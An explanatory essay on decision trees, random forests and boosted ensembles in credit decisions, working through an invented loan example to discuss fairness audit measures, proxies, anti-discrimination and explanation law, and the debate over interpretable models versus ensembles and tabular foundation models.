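# Tree ensembles, interpretability and fairness auditing

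## What are tree models, and what does a fairness audit measure?

A decision tree is a model that applies a sequence of tests to a case and gives the answer stored at the end of that sequence. The end points are called leaves, and the list of conditions that leads to a leaf is called a path. Banks and public authorities use these models to make decisions about people from tabular records, which have one row per person and one column per fact, or feature. Often they use a tree ensemble, which combines the outputs of many trees, sometimes hundreds, by adding, averaging or voting.

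A fairness audit checks whether a model's decisions treat groups or individuals unequally in ways that the law or a stated standard forbids. Auditing a model requires different information from explaining it, as even a very small example shows, so trees' reputation for being easy to explain does not mean they are easy to audit.

### A loan example

The figures in this example are invented and small enough to check by hand. A lender has 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups, A and B, which might be two ethnic groups. The lender records two features for each applicant: income (high or low) and postcode (north or south).

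| Income and postcode | Group A | Group B | Share who repay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, north | 45 | 10 | 90% | approve |
| High, south | 15 | 30 | 90% | approve |
| Low, north | 30 | 15 | 80% | approve |
| Low, south | 10 | 45 | 12 in 55 (about 22%) | refuse |

Within each row, people in A and people in B repay at the same rate. The groups differ only in how many of their members fall into each row. (Some of the counts behind the percentages below come out as fractions of a person; read them as averages.)

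The lender's tree does not take the applicant's group as an input. It first splits applicants by income, and everyone with a high income gets the loan. It then splits the low-income applicants by postcode, and those from the north get the loan while those from the south do not. The tree therefore has three leaves, and only one of them is a refusal.

### How a tree grows

Nobody writes these questions by hand. A learning algorithm picks them from past records whose outcomes the lender already knows; suppose that the 200 people above are those records. The algorithm tries every available question and keeps the one that leaves the resulting piles of records least mixed. A common measure of mixture is the Gini impurity,

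$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of records in the pile with outcome $k$. It equals the chance of mislabelling a record picked at random from the pile if one labels it at random too, in the pile's own proportions. With two outcomes the formula reduces to $2p(1-p)$, which is zero when everyone in the pile repays (or nobody does) and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at an even mix. The value of a split is the drop from the impurity before it to the average impurity after it, with each new pile weighted by its size:

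$$\Delta = G(\text{parent}) - \sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\, G(j).$$

In the loan data, 138 of the 200 borrowers repay, so the starting impurity is 2 × 0.69 × 0.31, or 0.428. A split on income gives one group in which 90% repay and another in which 48% do. Their impurities are 0.180 and 0.499, which average 0.340, a drop of 0.088. A split on postcode gives repayment rates of 85.5% and 52.5% and a drop of 0.054, so the tree splits on income first.

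The algorithm then repeats the search within each group. High-income applicants have a repayment rate of 90% in both postcode groups, so splitting them by postcode would not reduce impurity, and the branch ends there. Among low-income applicants, the repayment rate is 80% in one postcode group and 22% in the other, and splitting them reduces impurity from 0.499 to 0.332. No features are left after that split. Each leaf takes the majority outcome of its records, so the outcome is approval in the leaves with repayment rates of 90% and 80%, and refusal in the leaf with a rate of 22%.

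Real data have more columns, and a numerical column such as income in pounds offers many possible cut points. The algorithm stops when all the records in a pile share an outcome, when no split helps, or when it reaches the developer's limit on tree depth or leaf size. It is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split at each step and never goes back, so the finished tree may not be the best one of its size. The tree is also rather sensitive to the sample. The margin between 0.088 and 0.054 is small enough that a different 200 applicants could easily have put postcode at the top.

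### Many trees at once

In *Random Forests*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) made use of that sensitivity. He grew each tree on its own random sample of the training records, drawn with replacement, so each tree left out about a third of them. At every node, the algorithm could choose only among a few randomly picked features. He did not prune the trees (cut back their lower branches). The forest classifies a new case by majority vote, with one vote per tree.

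Breiman also derived an upper limit on the error of such a forest, which he expected to be loose but useful as a guide:

$$\text{error} \le \frac{\bar\rho\,(1-s^2)}{s^2}.$$

The strength $s$ is the average margin by which votes for the right answer exceed votes for the most popular wrong one, and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between trees. A forest therefore improves if its trees get better or if they make different mistakes. Choosing features at random helps make their mistakes different. Breiman also proved that the error approaches a fixed value as the number of trees grows. A developer can keep adding trees without causing overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in the training sample, so accuracy is not a reason to keep a forest small.

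One of his test sets was a German credit file of 1,000 people with 24 features each. Forests of 100 trees misclassified 24.4% of the people held back for testing, while the individual trees in them misclassified 33.3%. This comparison slightly overstates the forest's advantage, because each of its trees is deliberately limited in its choice of features. A single tree that could choose from all the features and was pruned would probably have done better than 33.3%.

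Gradient-boosted trees grow one after another, each correcting the errors left by those before it. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, treated a tree as a set of regions $R_j$ that do not overlap, with one number $b_j$ for each, so that the tree's output is

$$h(x) = \sum_j b_j\,\mathbf{1}(x \in R_j),$$

which only means "find the region that $x$ falls into and return its number". The ensemble is a running sum, $F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \rho_m h_m(x)$, where $\rho_m$ sets the size of the step. If the aim is to minimise squared error, each new tree fits the current residuals, the differences between the true outcomes and the predictions so far. For other measures of error the new tree fits the gradient, the direction in which the predictions should move to reduce the error fastest; hence the name.

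In the loan data, repayment counts as 1 and default as 0, and every applicant starts at the average, 0.69. The first tree splits once, on income, adding 0.21 for high incomes and subtracting 0.21 for low ones, which gives scores of 0.90 and 0.48. The average error is now zero for high-income applicants, but the score is too low for the low-income north and too high for the low-income south. The second tree splits once, on postcode, adding 0.144 for the north and subtracting 0.144 for the south. The four scores, in the order of the table, are then 1.04, 0.76, 0.62 and 0.34. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the low-income south is refused, as with the single tree.

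No path in this ensemble contains the condition "low income and south", so the refusal results from adding the trees' outputs. High-income applicants from the south also score lower than those from the north, although they repay just as often. Removing this error requires trees with at least two questions. The score of 1.04 also cannot be a probability, which is one reason Friedman's version for yes-or-no outcomes adds up contributions to the log-odds and converts the total into a probability at the end.

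### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model, such as the lender's tree, has a structure that a person can follow without a second method to explain it. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. It might be a ranking of features by importance, a set of Shapley values (shares of a prediction credited to each feature), or a surrogate (a simpler model trained to imitate the complex one).

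In the two founding papers on ensembles, Breiman and Friedman described their models differently. Breiman called the forest a "black box" whose mechanism users would need help to understand, and he offered importance scores as a start. Friedman advertised boosted trees as interpretable, but in the same paper he also supplied separate tools for interpreting them, which are post-hoc explanations by the definitions above. Some ensembles fall between black boxes and interpretable models. For instance, an explainable boosting machine limits each tree to one or two features, so a person can plot each feature's effect.

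The path through a single tree is the computation itself, so it always shows an auditor how the model reached its prediction, whereas a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model.

### What the law forbids

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law restricts different treatment. The United Kingdom's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine: sex, race, age, sexual orientation, disability, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. Race includes colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins. Under the Act, a person discriminates directly by treating someone less favourably because of such a characteristic. A person discriminates indirectly by applying to everybody a criterion or practice that puts people who share a characteristic, including the person who complains, at a particular disadvantage, unless they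 can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Guidance from Acas, the British workplace advisory service, points out that this can happen without intent.

On its face, the lender's tree does not discriminate directly, because the group is not one of its inputs. The postcode question may discriminate indirectly, because it disadvantages B much more than A. A British lender would have to justify the question, presumably by citing the 22% repayment rate.

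American lawyers draw a similar distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact, but whether disparate impact applies to credit is now disputed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating based on characteristics including race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. For almost fifty years, the regulation under the act allowed claims about effects as well as treatment. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, reversed this position in April 2026. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argued that the statute has no language about effects, and that liability for effects may push lenders to consider prohibited characteristics to protect themselves. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change. Opponents cited the act's legislative history,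 and some argued that a test of effects matters even more as lending comes to depend on complex automated systems.

The rule takes effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Civil rights and community development groups sued in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement for the plaintiffs' lawyers. Law360 counted it as the second suit against the rule. Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims by other routes. The Supreme Court accepts such claims under the Fair Housing Act and has never decided whether the credit act allows them. New Jersey also has its own disparate-impact rule, which mortgage lenders have challenged in court, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero,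 2026). Whether a lender must justify a gap in approvals may therefore depend on where it lends.

### Proxies

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call removing the protected attribute from the data ineffective, because other features can often be used to predict it. A permitted feature that helps predict the protected attribute is called a proxy. In the loan example, 75 of the 100 southern applicants belong to B, so anyone who guesses a person's group from the postcode alone will be right three times in four. In the leaf that holds the refusals, 45 of 55 people belong to B.

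Commercial data can contain much more detail than a postcode. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) discusses a press report about an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments by browsing, location and shopping habits, and a credit card company that used the segments to choose which card to show each visitor. Either firm could steer minority customers towards worse offers without having a column for race.

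Proxies are hard to deal with because they can also help predict the outcome. In the example, postcode carries a good deal of information about group membership, but among low-income applicants it also separates people who mostly repay from people who mostly do not.

### Measuring unequal outcomes

The simplest measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share who receive the favourable decision. The tree approves 90 of the 100 applicants in A and 55 of the 100 in B, a gap of 0.35. Some auditors prefer to divide B's approval rate by A's, which gives 0.61, below the 0.8 that Hardt and colleagues mention as a legal rule of thumb.

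Dwork et al. and Hardt et al. both object to demographic parity as a definition of fairness. A lender can equalize approval rates while selecting applicants less carefully in one group than in the other. For example, the lender could close the gap by approving 35 more applicants from B, all from the low-income south, of whom about eight would repay. It could also refuse 35 high-income applicants from A. Either way the rates would match, but few people would call the result fair. They also object that parity rules out even a perfect forecast. A lender who approved exactly the applicants who would repay would approve 80% of A and 58% of B.

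Hardt and colleagues proposed comparing people in different groups who have the same outcome. Their equal opportunity criterion requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in both groups. A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates, where a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
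| Approved, among all applicants | 90% | 55% |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 97% | 83% |
| Approved, among those who would default (false positive rate) | 61% | 17% |
| Repay, among those approved | 87% | 87% |

All four rows describe the same 200 decisions. In the second row, B's disadvantage shrinks to 14 percentage points, but about one in six people in B who would have repaid still gets no loan. The third row shows that the tree's mistakes in the applicant's favour go mostly to A. In the last row, the tree appears to treat the two groups equally, so a lender facing criticism would probably cite that row.

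The loan example uses invented numbers, but it illustrates a proven result. Hardt and colleagues cite a proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that a score can violate equalized odds even when people with equal scores repay equally often in each group. Whether a high false positive rate helps or harms a group also depends on the application. It favours the group in lending but burdens it in fraud detection, where a false positive is an innocent person under investigation.

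### Treating similar people alike

Group rates leave open what happens to any one person. Dwork and colleagues defined individual fairness as the requirement that similar people receive similar decisions, and they put it as an inequality:

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y).$$

The right side is the distance between people $x$ and $y$ for the task, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1. The left side is the distance between the decision probabilities that the model $M$ gives $x$ and those it gives $y$. If a model approves one person with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.5, the left side is 0.3, so the two people must differ by at least 0.3 for the inequality to hold.

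An ordinary tree either approves or refuses an applicant, rather than assigning a probability of approval, so its two possible decisions are a full 1 apart. Take two low-income applicants on either side of the postcode line. The tree treats them fairly only if the metric also places them the maximum distance apart. A critic of the lender would say it shouldn't, because they differ only in address, while the lender would say it should, because one is almost four times as likely to repay. The definition cannot settle this disagreement, because it takes the metric as given. Dwork and colleagues admit that finding a metric is among the hardest parts of their proposal, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply one, in public and open to revision. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) adds that people who count as similar in one context may not in another.

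Individual fairness does not guarantee equal rates either. Dwork and colleagues proved that it brings demographic parity only when the two groups have similar distributions of the relevant characteristics, which A and B do not have.

A flip test is a narrower check in which the auditor changes only a person's protected attribute and sees whether the decision changes. The lender's tree trivially passes for all 200 applicants because group was never an input. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes counterfactual fairness, which goes further by comparing a person with who they would have been if their protected attribute had been different. The lender's tree could fail this test, since someone born into the other group might well live at a different postcode. The test requires a causal model of how group affects address, and people can disagree about that model too.

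### What the auditor has in hand

The measures an auditor can compute depend on what they have access to. An auditor with a list of decisions and group labels can quickly calculate the approval gap. The labels are often hard to get because lenders may not hold them, in which case auditors estimate group membership from other information.

Calculating the middle rows of the table also requires outcomes, but a lender learns only whether its borrowers repay, not whether refused applicants would have. The figures of 97% and 83% are exact only because the example specifies the missing outcomes, which a real auditor would have to estimate.

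Sometimes the auditor can only submit made-up applications, called queries, and note the answers. The auditor can recover the whole rule in the lender's tree with four queries. With twenty yes-or-no features, there are more than a million combinations, so the auditor has to choose which to try.

The model file gives the exact rule, and anyone can read it if the model is a single small tree. But the file contains nothing about who lives in the south. If the same tree were applied to a population in which groups A and B had the same incomes and addresses, the gap of 0.35 would disappear. An auditor who has only the file can see that postcode determines the decision for low-income applicants, but cannot tell whether this disadvantages any group.

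Hardt and colleagues call a measure oblivious if it uses only decisions or scores, outcomes and the protected attribute. They favour such measures partly because the way a score is computed is often secret. They also proved that two situations can give the same results on every oblivious measure even though the features, the group and the outcome depend on one another in different ways, so that most people would judge their fairness differently. To tell such situations apart, an auditor has to know something about the features and how the model uses them.

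## Why are tree models chosen where decisions must be explained?

A lender that refuses someone a loan often has to tell them why. People commonly give four reasons for using tree models in such cases: a path through a tree can serve as the explanation, trees work on ordinary records with little preparation, their thresholds resemble written rules, and tree ensembles predict well. But using a path as the explanation depends on having a single small tree, and ensembles combine many trees, so a lender may not be able to get every advantage from the same model.

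### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the decision. This right is in the statute, so the CFPB's April 2026 rule on disparate impact does not remove it. Under Regulation B, the lender must give the principal reasons and cannot just write that the applicant's score was too low. The lender does not have to explain how each factor counted against the applicant. In the loan example, a notice citing income and postcode would probably be enough.

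The EU Court of Justice set a more demanding standard in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that a company could instead tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

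A lender using a three-leaf tree can easily follow that suggestion by telling a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with a high income or a northern postcode. Sending her the file of a 500-tree forest would fail the court's test.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of a "high-risk" system listed in Annex III, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision (RGPD, *Article 86*). The law firm Cobalt's note *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives creditworthiness assessment as one of the Annex III uses. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

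It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The EU amended the act in July 2026 to give companies more time. Under the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. A company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, though an applicant could reply that Annex III already names credit scoring.

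Under the amended Article 111, published on EUR-Lex, the act covers high-risk systems already in service when the high-risk rules start only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender that installs a model in early 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never have to explain its decisions under Article 86, although the GDPR would still apply.

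None of these laws requires a tree or any other interpretable model. A lender can use an ensemble and explain its decisions with a separate method, as long as the explanation is accurate. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient boosting, often with a post-hoc explanation, as the standard way to build a highly accurate credit scorecard. These laws alone therefore do not explain why anyone would choose a single tree.

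### A path as a reason

All the refused applicants in the loan example follow the same path through the tree, which is low income and a southern postcode. This path is short enough to print in a letter, and a letter that repeats it must be accurate because the path is the rule the model used.

However, another tree could make the same decisions for different reasons. Suppose the algorithm had split on postcode first and then on income among southern applicants. All 200 decisions would stay the same, but a high-income applicant from the north would get her loan because of her postcode instead of her income. The problem is worse with real data. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), Breiman reported that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error on test data. A path therefore shows exactly how one model reached a decision, but it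 is only weak evidence of which facts matter for repayment.

Readers can easily mistake a split in a tree for an explanation. In the late 1970s Breiman studied delays in Colorado's criminal courts and grew a large tree to predict the time from arraignment to sentencing. When he showed it to an audience of judges, he deliberately made no comment on a split that separated District N, where cases took longer. On his way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." Breiman told the story to show how readable trees are, and it does show that, but the judge also inferred a cause. The tree contained nothing about why cases in District N took longer; the district might have had harder cases or fewer judges.

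### Ordinary records and written rules

A split on a numerical column uses only the order of the values, so a tree can divide the records into the same groups whether income is measured in pounds, in thousands of pounds or on a logarithmic scale. It can also use columns with different units together without rescaling them. This helps with explanation, because the path through the tree refers to facts that the applicant would recognise. Baesens and colleagues, by contrast, compressed any data set with more than 99 features into at most 99 "principal components", each a weighted mixture of the original columns. That is reasonable in a test of accuracy, but an applicant could not make sense of a refusal based on such a mixture.

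Tree models sometimes need a lot of preparation. In a project for the US Environmental Protection Agency, Breiman tried to predict from a compound's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine. He tried standard methods first, but they were hard to apply because the spectra varied in length. A tree reached 95% accuracy both for compounds with chlorine and for those without, but only after he had researched the chemistry and designed 1,500 yes-or-no questions that suited a spectrum of any length.

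Trees are also no longer unusual in accepting messy tables. A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on a very large number of tables, often synthetic ones. Given a lender's past records and new cases, it predicts the new outcomes without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes one that accepts numerical and categorical columns and missing values. The model also ranks each value within its column and uses the ranks as part of its input. Like a tree's splits, these ranks stay the same if the column is converted to a logarithmic scale.

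The third argument is that a tree path looks like a rule a person might have written. The EU, for instance, defines a small mid-cap company as one with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover of at most €150 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A path has the same form, so a credit officer can compare it with the lender's written policy and object if the two conflict.

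But the two kinds of threshold are set in different ways. Officials chose 750 employees, and someone can ask them to defend or change the number. A learning algorithm picks a cut-off because it sorted past records slightly better than the alternatives, and training on a new sample may move it. Telling an applicant that they fell £50 short of such a cut-off clearly explains the refusal, but doesn't justify where the cut-off was set.

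### Breiman's grades

Breiman gave letter grades to two of his own methods, decision trees and random forests. Trees got an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Forests got an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because working out how 100 trees had produced a majority vote would be "a Herculean task". The interpretability grades were his own judgement. To support the prediction grades, he had measurements from ten data sets, in which the single trees were grown by CART (classification and regression trees), the method he and three colleagues published in 1984.

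| Data set | Single tree, % wrong | Forest, % wrong | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 | 51% |
| Ionosphere | 11.2 | 5.5 | 51% |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 | 4% |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 | 28% |
| Soybean | 8.6 | 5.7 | 34% |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 | 73% |
| Satellite | 14.8 | 8.6 | 42% |
| Shuttle | 0.062 | 0.007 | 89% |
| DNA | 6.2 | 3.9 | 37% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 | 64% |

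For the first five data sets, which are small, he held back a random tenth of the records, trained on the rest, and averaged the errors over 100 repetitions. The other five came with separate test sets. The forest had the lower error on all ten, although the 89% for the shuttle data means one mistake instead of nine in 14,500 cases. On four of the larger sets, he also compared the forest with 18 classifiers from an earlier project. It ranked first on all four, while the next best method had an average rank of 7.3.

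The argument that tree models are explainable therefore applies to single trees, while the argument that they are accurate applies to forests. A lender that picks an ensemble because "trees are explainable" is relying on the interpretability grade that Breiman gave to single trees. Breiman saw a general conflict between simplicity and accuracy, which he called the Occam dilemma. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand the result.

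### Rudin's reply

Cynthia Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that this conflict does not exist for most tabular problems. Her argument starts from noise, meaning that cases with identical records can have different outcomes. In the loan data, 12 of the 55 low-income southern applicants repay, and nothing in the records distinguishes them from the other 43. The three-leaf tree misclassifies 31 of the 200 applicants, and no model that uses only income and postcode can misclassify fewer, however complex it is.

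Noise also makes a complex model more likely to overfit, so developers restrict its complexity. A larger share of the models still allowed then perform about equally well. Breiman called this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses tell very different stories about the same event. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind that are almost as accurate as the best one.

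Next, Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set probably contains simple models. She pictures the set as a region in a space of functions. If the region is big enough to hold a ball around some complicated function, the ball will also include smoother functions close to it, and some of these may belong to a simpler class. She notes that this requires the simpler class to approximate the complex one well enough.

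Rudin points out that when Breiman gave trees a B for prediction, he was grading CART, one algorithm for building them, and not trees in general. CART is greedy, so it may miss a tree that is both small and accurate.

Newer methods search over whole trees. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) describes a common approach, which limits the tree's depth and adds a penalty for size. If each leaf costs $\lambda$, the lowest achievable cost for a set of records $D$ with $d$ levels of questions left is

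$$L(D,d)=\min\Big\{\lambda+e(D),\ \min_f\big[L(D_f,d-1)+L(D_{\bar f},d-1)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $e(D)$ is the number of mistakes from making $D$ a single leaf, divided by the total number of training records. The algorithm can either stop and incur the penalty for one leaf, or split on the best feature $f$ and solve the same problem separately for the records with that feature and those without it. It has to stop when no questions are left.

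In the loan example, if each leaf adds a penalty of 0.03 to the error rate, a greedy algorithm that splits only when accuracy improves by more than this penalty makes no splits. Approving everyone is wrong for 31% of applicants, and the best single split (on income) reduces that to 29%, a gain of only 0.02. The greedy algorithm therefore approves everyone, for a total of 0.34. A search that looks two questions ahead finds the three-leaf tree, which has 15.5% errors and a total of 0.245. A greedy algorithm that uses Gini impurity instead found the same tree, but the example shows how choosing one split at a time can miss a good small tree.

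Rudin writes that current software can find accurate sparse trees (trees with few leaves) in seconds or minutes, even for large data sets, and can also list the whole Rashomon set. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents a method for listing the trees in this set from best to worst, so a user can stop after the first few. A lender could then choose the tree whose thresholds are easiest to defend, or the one that treats groups most equally.

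Rudin also draws on her experience predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, work she began in 2007 using dispatchers' typed notes and cable records that went back to the 1880s. Boosting did no better than logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, and the engineers could understand the simpler model well enough to help correct the data. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, had made a similar point in a published comment on Breiman's essay. Hoadley's models performed equally well with anywhere from 27 to 36 characteristics, and his scorecard slightly beat a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this case was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

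### Where simple models fall short

Rudin does not extend the argument to problems with little noise, such as recognising objects in photographs, where she accepts that neural networks dominate. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, so a more complex model can keep improving.

Breiman's table mostly fits this distinction. Diabetes looks like a noisy problem, since even the forest misclassified about 24% of people, and it beat CART by only about one person in a hundred. The forest removed far more of CART's errors on letters and digits, where the correct answer is rarely in doubt. The glass data fit less well, because errors were common but the forest still improved greatly on CART. Predicting loan repayment is presumably more like predicting diabetes than reading letters, which helps Rudin's case in the field where explanations matter most.

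Even if the argument is right, it does not show that the simple model will be a tree. Rudin calls a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. This includes scorecards and generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature. Neither her manhole model nor Hoadley's scorecard was a single tree, and neither gives an applicant a decision path. Some relationships are also better represented by a curve. Rudin's example is the risk of reoffending, which falls with age and then levels off. A tree has to represent this curve as steps, so a person's predicted risk may drop sharply on a birthday.

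Her essay also has no table comparing optimised trees with ensembles. The evidence that ensembles still outperform single trees on credit data is indirect. Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods for predicting loan defaults, but none was a single tree, and the simplest reference model was logistic regression. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. CatBoost is a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees, and TabPFN-3 is the version before TabPFN-3.5.

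| Test | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 loans (nine data sets) | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| 15% of borrowers default (six large data sets) | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| 0.25% of borrowers default (same six) | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

When loans or defaults are scarce, boosting has almost no advantage over logistic regression, as Rudin would expect. With plenty of both, it leads by 0.054, which is too much for a lender to ignore. She could answer that logistic regression is too simple and that an optimised tree or an additive model would close most of the gap. That may be true of additive models, but a small tree gives everyone in a leaf the same score, so one with eight leaves can sort borrowers into at most eight levels of risk. This matters mainly to lenders that set an interest rate for each borrower rather than only approving or refusing loans.

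### Ensembles and tabular foundation models

For many years boosted trees were the default choice for tabular data, but they have lost their lead on small and medium-sized tables. *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 data sets selected from 1,053. The best neural networks, including foundation models on the smaller tables, matched or beat boosted trees. By September 2026 TabPFN-3.5 ranked first among 89 methods on TabArena, and its strongest version won 96% of its comparisons with the best method that was not a foundation model. The rest of the top ten were other foundation models or systems that automatically tune and combine many models.

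Results are more mixed on harder data. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested models on 142 data sets, some of which required predictions about a later period or a group missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. In June 2026 the open foundation models still did worse than carefully tuned conventional methods on large tables and new groups. TabPFN-3.5 has since ranked first overall, but Prior Labs found that conventional neural networks still did better on large tables, later periods and new groups. Boosted trees still win on some individual data sets. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the boosting program XGBoost scored 0.819 against TabPFN-3's 0.792 on MIMIC, a set of intensive-care records, but 0.828 against TabPFN-3's 0.842 on diabetes data.

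The differences on loan data are small. Baesens and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.764 for TabPFN-3 and 0.750 for CatBoost across their 14 loan-default data sets, even though they tuned CatBoost and did not tune TabPFN-3. Foundation models still achieved the best score in 57 of 70 test runs. Rudin had written that complex neural networks have not made a dent in noisy problems "because they can't". These results contradict that claim, although the small gap fits her broader point that good methods tend to perform alike on noisy data.

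A lender that must give reasons would gain this extra accuracy but find the predictions harder to explain. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters and no decision paths, and each prediction depends on both its earlier training and the past loans that the lender supplies. Baesens and colleagues write that validators would need to check whether an explanation is stable when those loans change, and whether it reflects the lender's own records or patterns from the earlier training. TabPFN-3 also underestimated the average default rate in all 14 data sets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, whereas CatBoost tended to overestimate it. A lender can correct such errors with a separate calibration step. A lender using TabPFN may also have to pay licence fees and depend on an outside supplier, whereas it can train and keep a boosted ensemble itself.

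## Can people follow a single tree, and do they notice unfairness in it?

A lender that uses one small tree can print the exact path behind every decision. A refused applicant needs to follow only her own path, but someone checking for discrimination has to understand the whole tree and know something about the people it sorts.

### What it means to understand a tree

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers often call models interpretable without defining the word. He distinguished transparency of the whole model (simulatability), of its parts (decomposability) and of the method that trained it (algorithmic transparency).

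A model is simulatable if a person can take someone's data and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The lender's three-leaf tree easily meets this standard. Large trees are harder to judge, because the size of the whole tree can grow much faster than the work needed for one prediction. A full tree with 20 levels of tests has more than a million leaves, but each case goes through only 20 tests. In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) used a set of bank records to grow a tree with 734 paths, none with more than 19 tests. A patient customer could check her own result in that tree, but an auditor who wanted to know how it treats everybody would have to read and compare all 734 paths.

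Nobody has established the size at which a tree stops being simulatable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which uses Lipton's categories, limits the depth of its trees to keep them simulatable. Lipton concluded that no type of model is interpretable by nature, and that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Depth matters much less here. A node that tests whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150 is as easy to read in a huge tree as in a small one, if the reader understands what the columns mean. Even a small tree grown on principal components would not be decomposable. Parts can also mislead people who read them in isolation. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending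 on whether the model also includes old age. Similarly, the postcode question in the lender's tree affects only people with low incomes, but a reader can learn this only from the condition above it.

Algorithmic transparency means understanding how training behaves. For a linear model, we can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton did not apply this standard to trees, but they seem to meet it in part. Anyone can repeat the arithmetic that put income at the top of the lender's tree, and the newer search methods that Rudin favours can find a tree that is provably the best of its size. But neither these methods nor the greedy algorithm can guarantee that a tree trained on next year's data will look like this year's.

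So a deep tree mainly fails on simulatability, and it fails for the auditor sooner than for the applicant.

### Conditions that make no difference

The tree approves a low-income applicant from the north, and her path has two conditions, low income and then a northern postcode. But the tree approves everyone from the north, so her income made no difference, even though it comes first on her path. "North" alone is a sufficient reason for her approval, meaning a set of feature values that fixes the decision whatever the other values are.

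Izza and colleagues call such a path redundant. A condition can be removed from a path if the remaining ones still contradict every path to the opposite answer. The lender's tree has a single path to refusal, low income and south. "North" contradicts that path, so "low income" can go, but "north" has to stay because "low income" alone does not contradict it. A computer can usually run this check on a whole tree in well under a second.

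Redundancy is not a sign of bad training. The lender's rule amounts to "approve if income is high or the postcode is northern", and the tree tests one feature at a time. Whichever feature comes first, some applicants fail that test and pass the other, and their path records both. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved a general version of this. Suppose that any one of $m$ yes-or-no facts is enough for approval:

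$$f(x_1,\dots,x_m) = x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \dots \lor x_m.$$

Every tree that computes this rule correctly has a path with $m$ conditions, even though one would be enough. If there are ten grounds for approval, that path contains nine that the applicant didn't meet, followed by the one that got her the loan.

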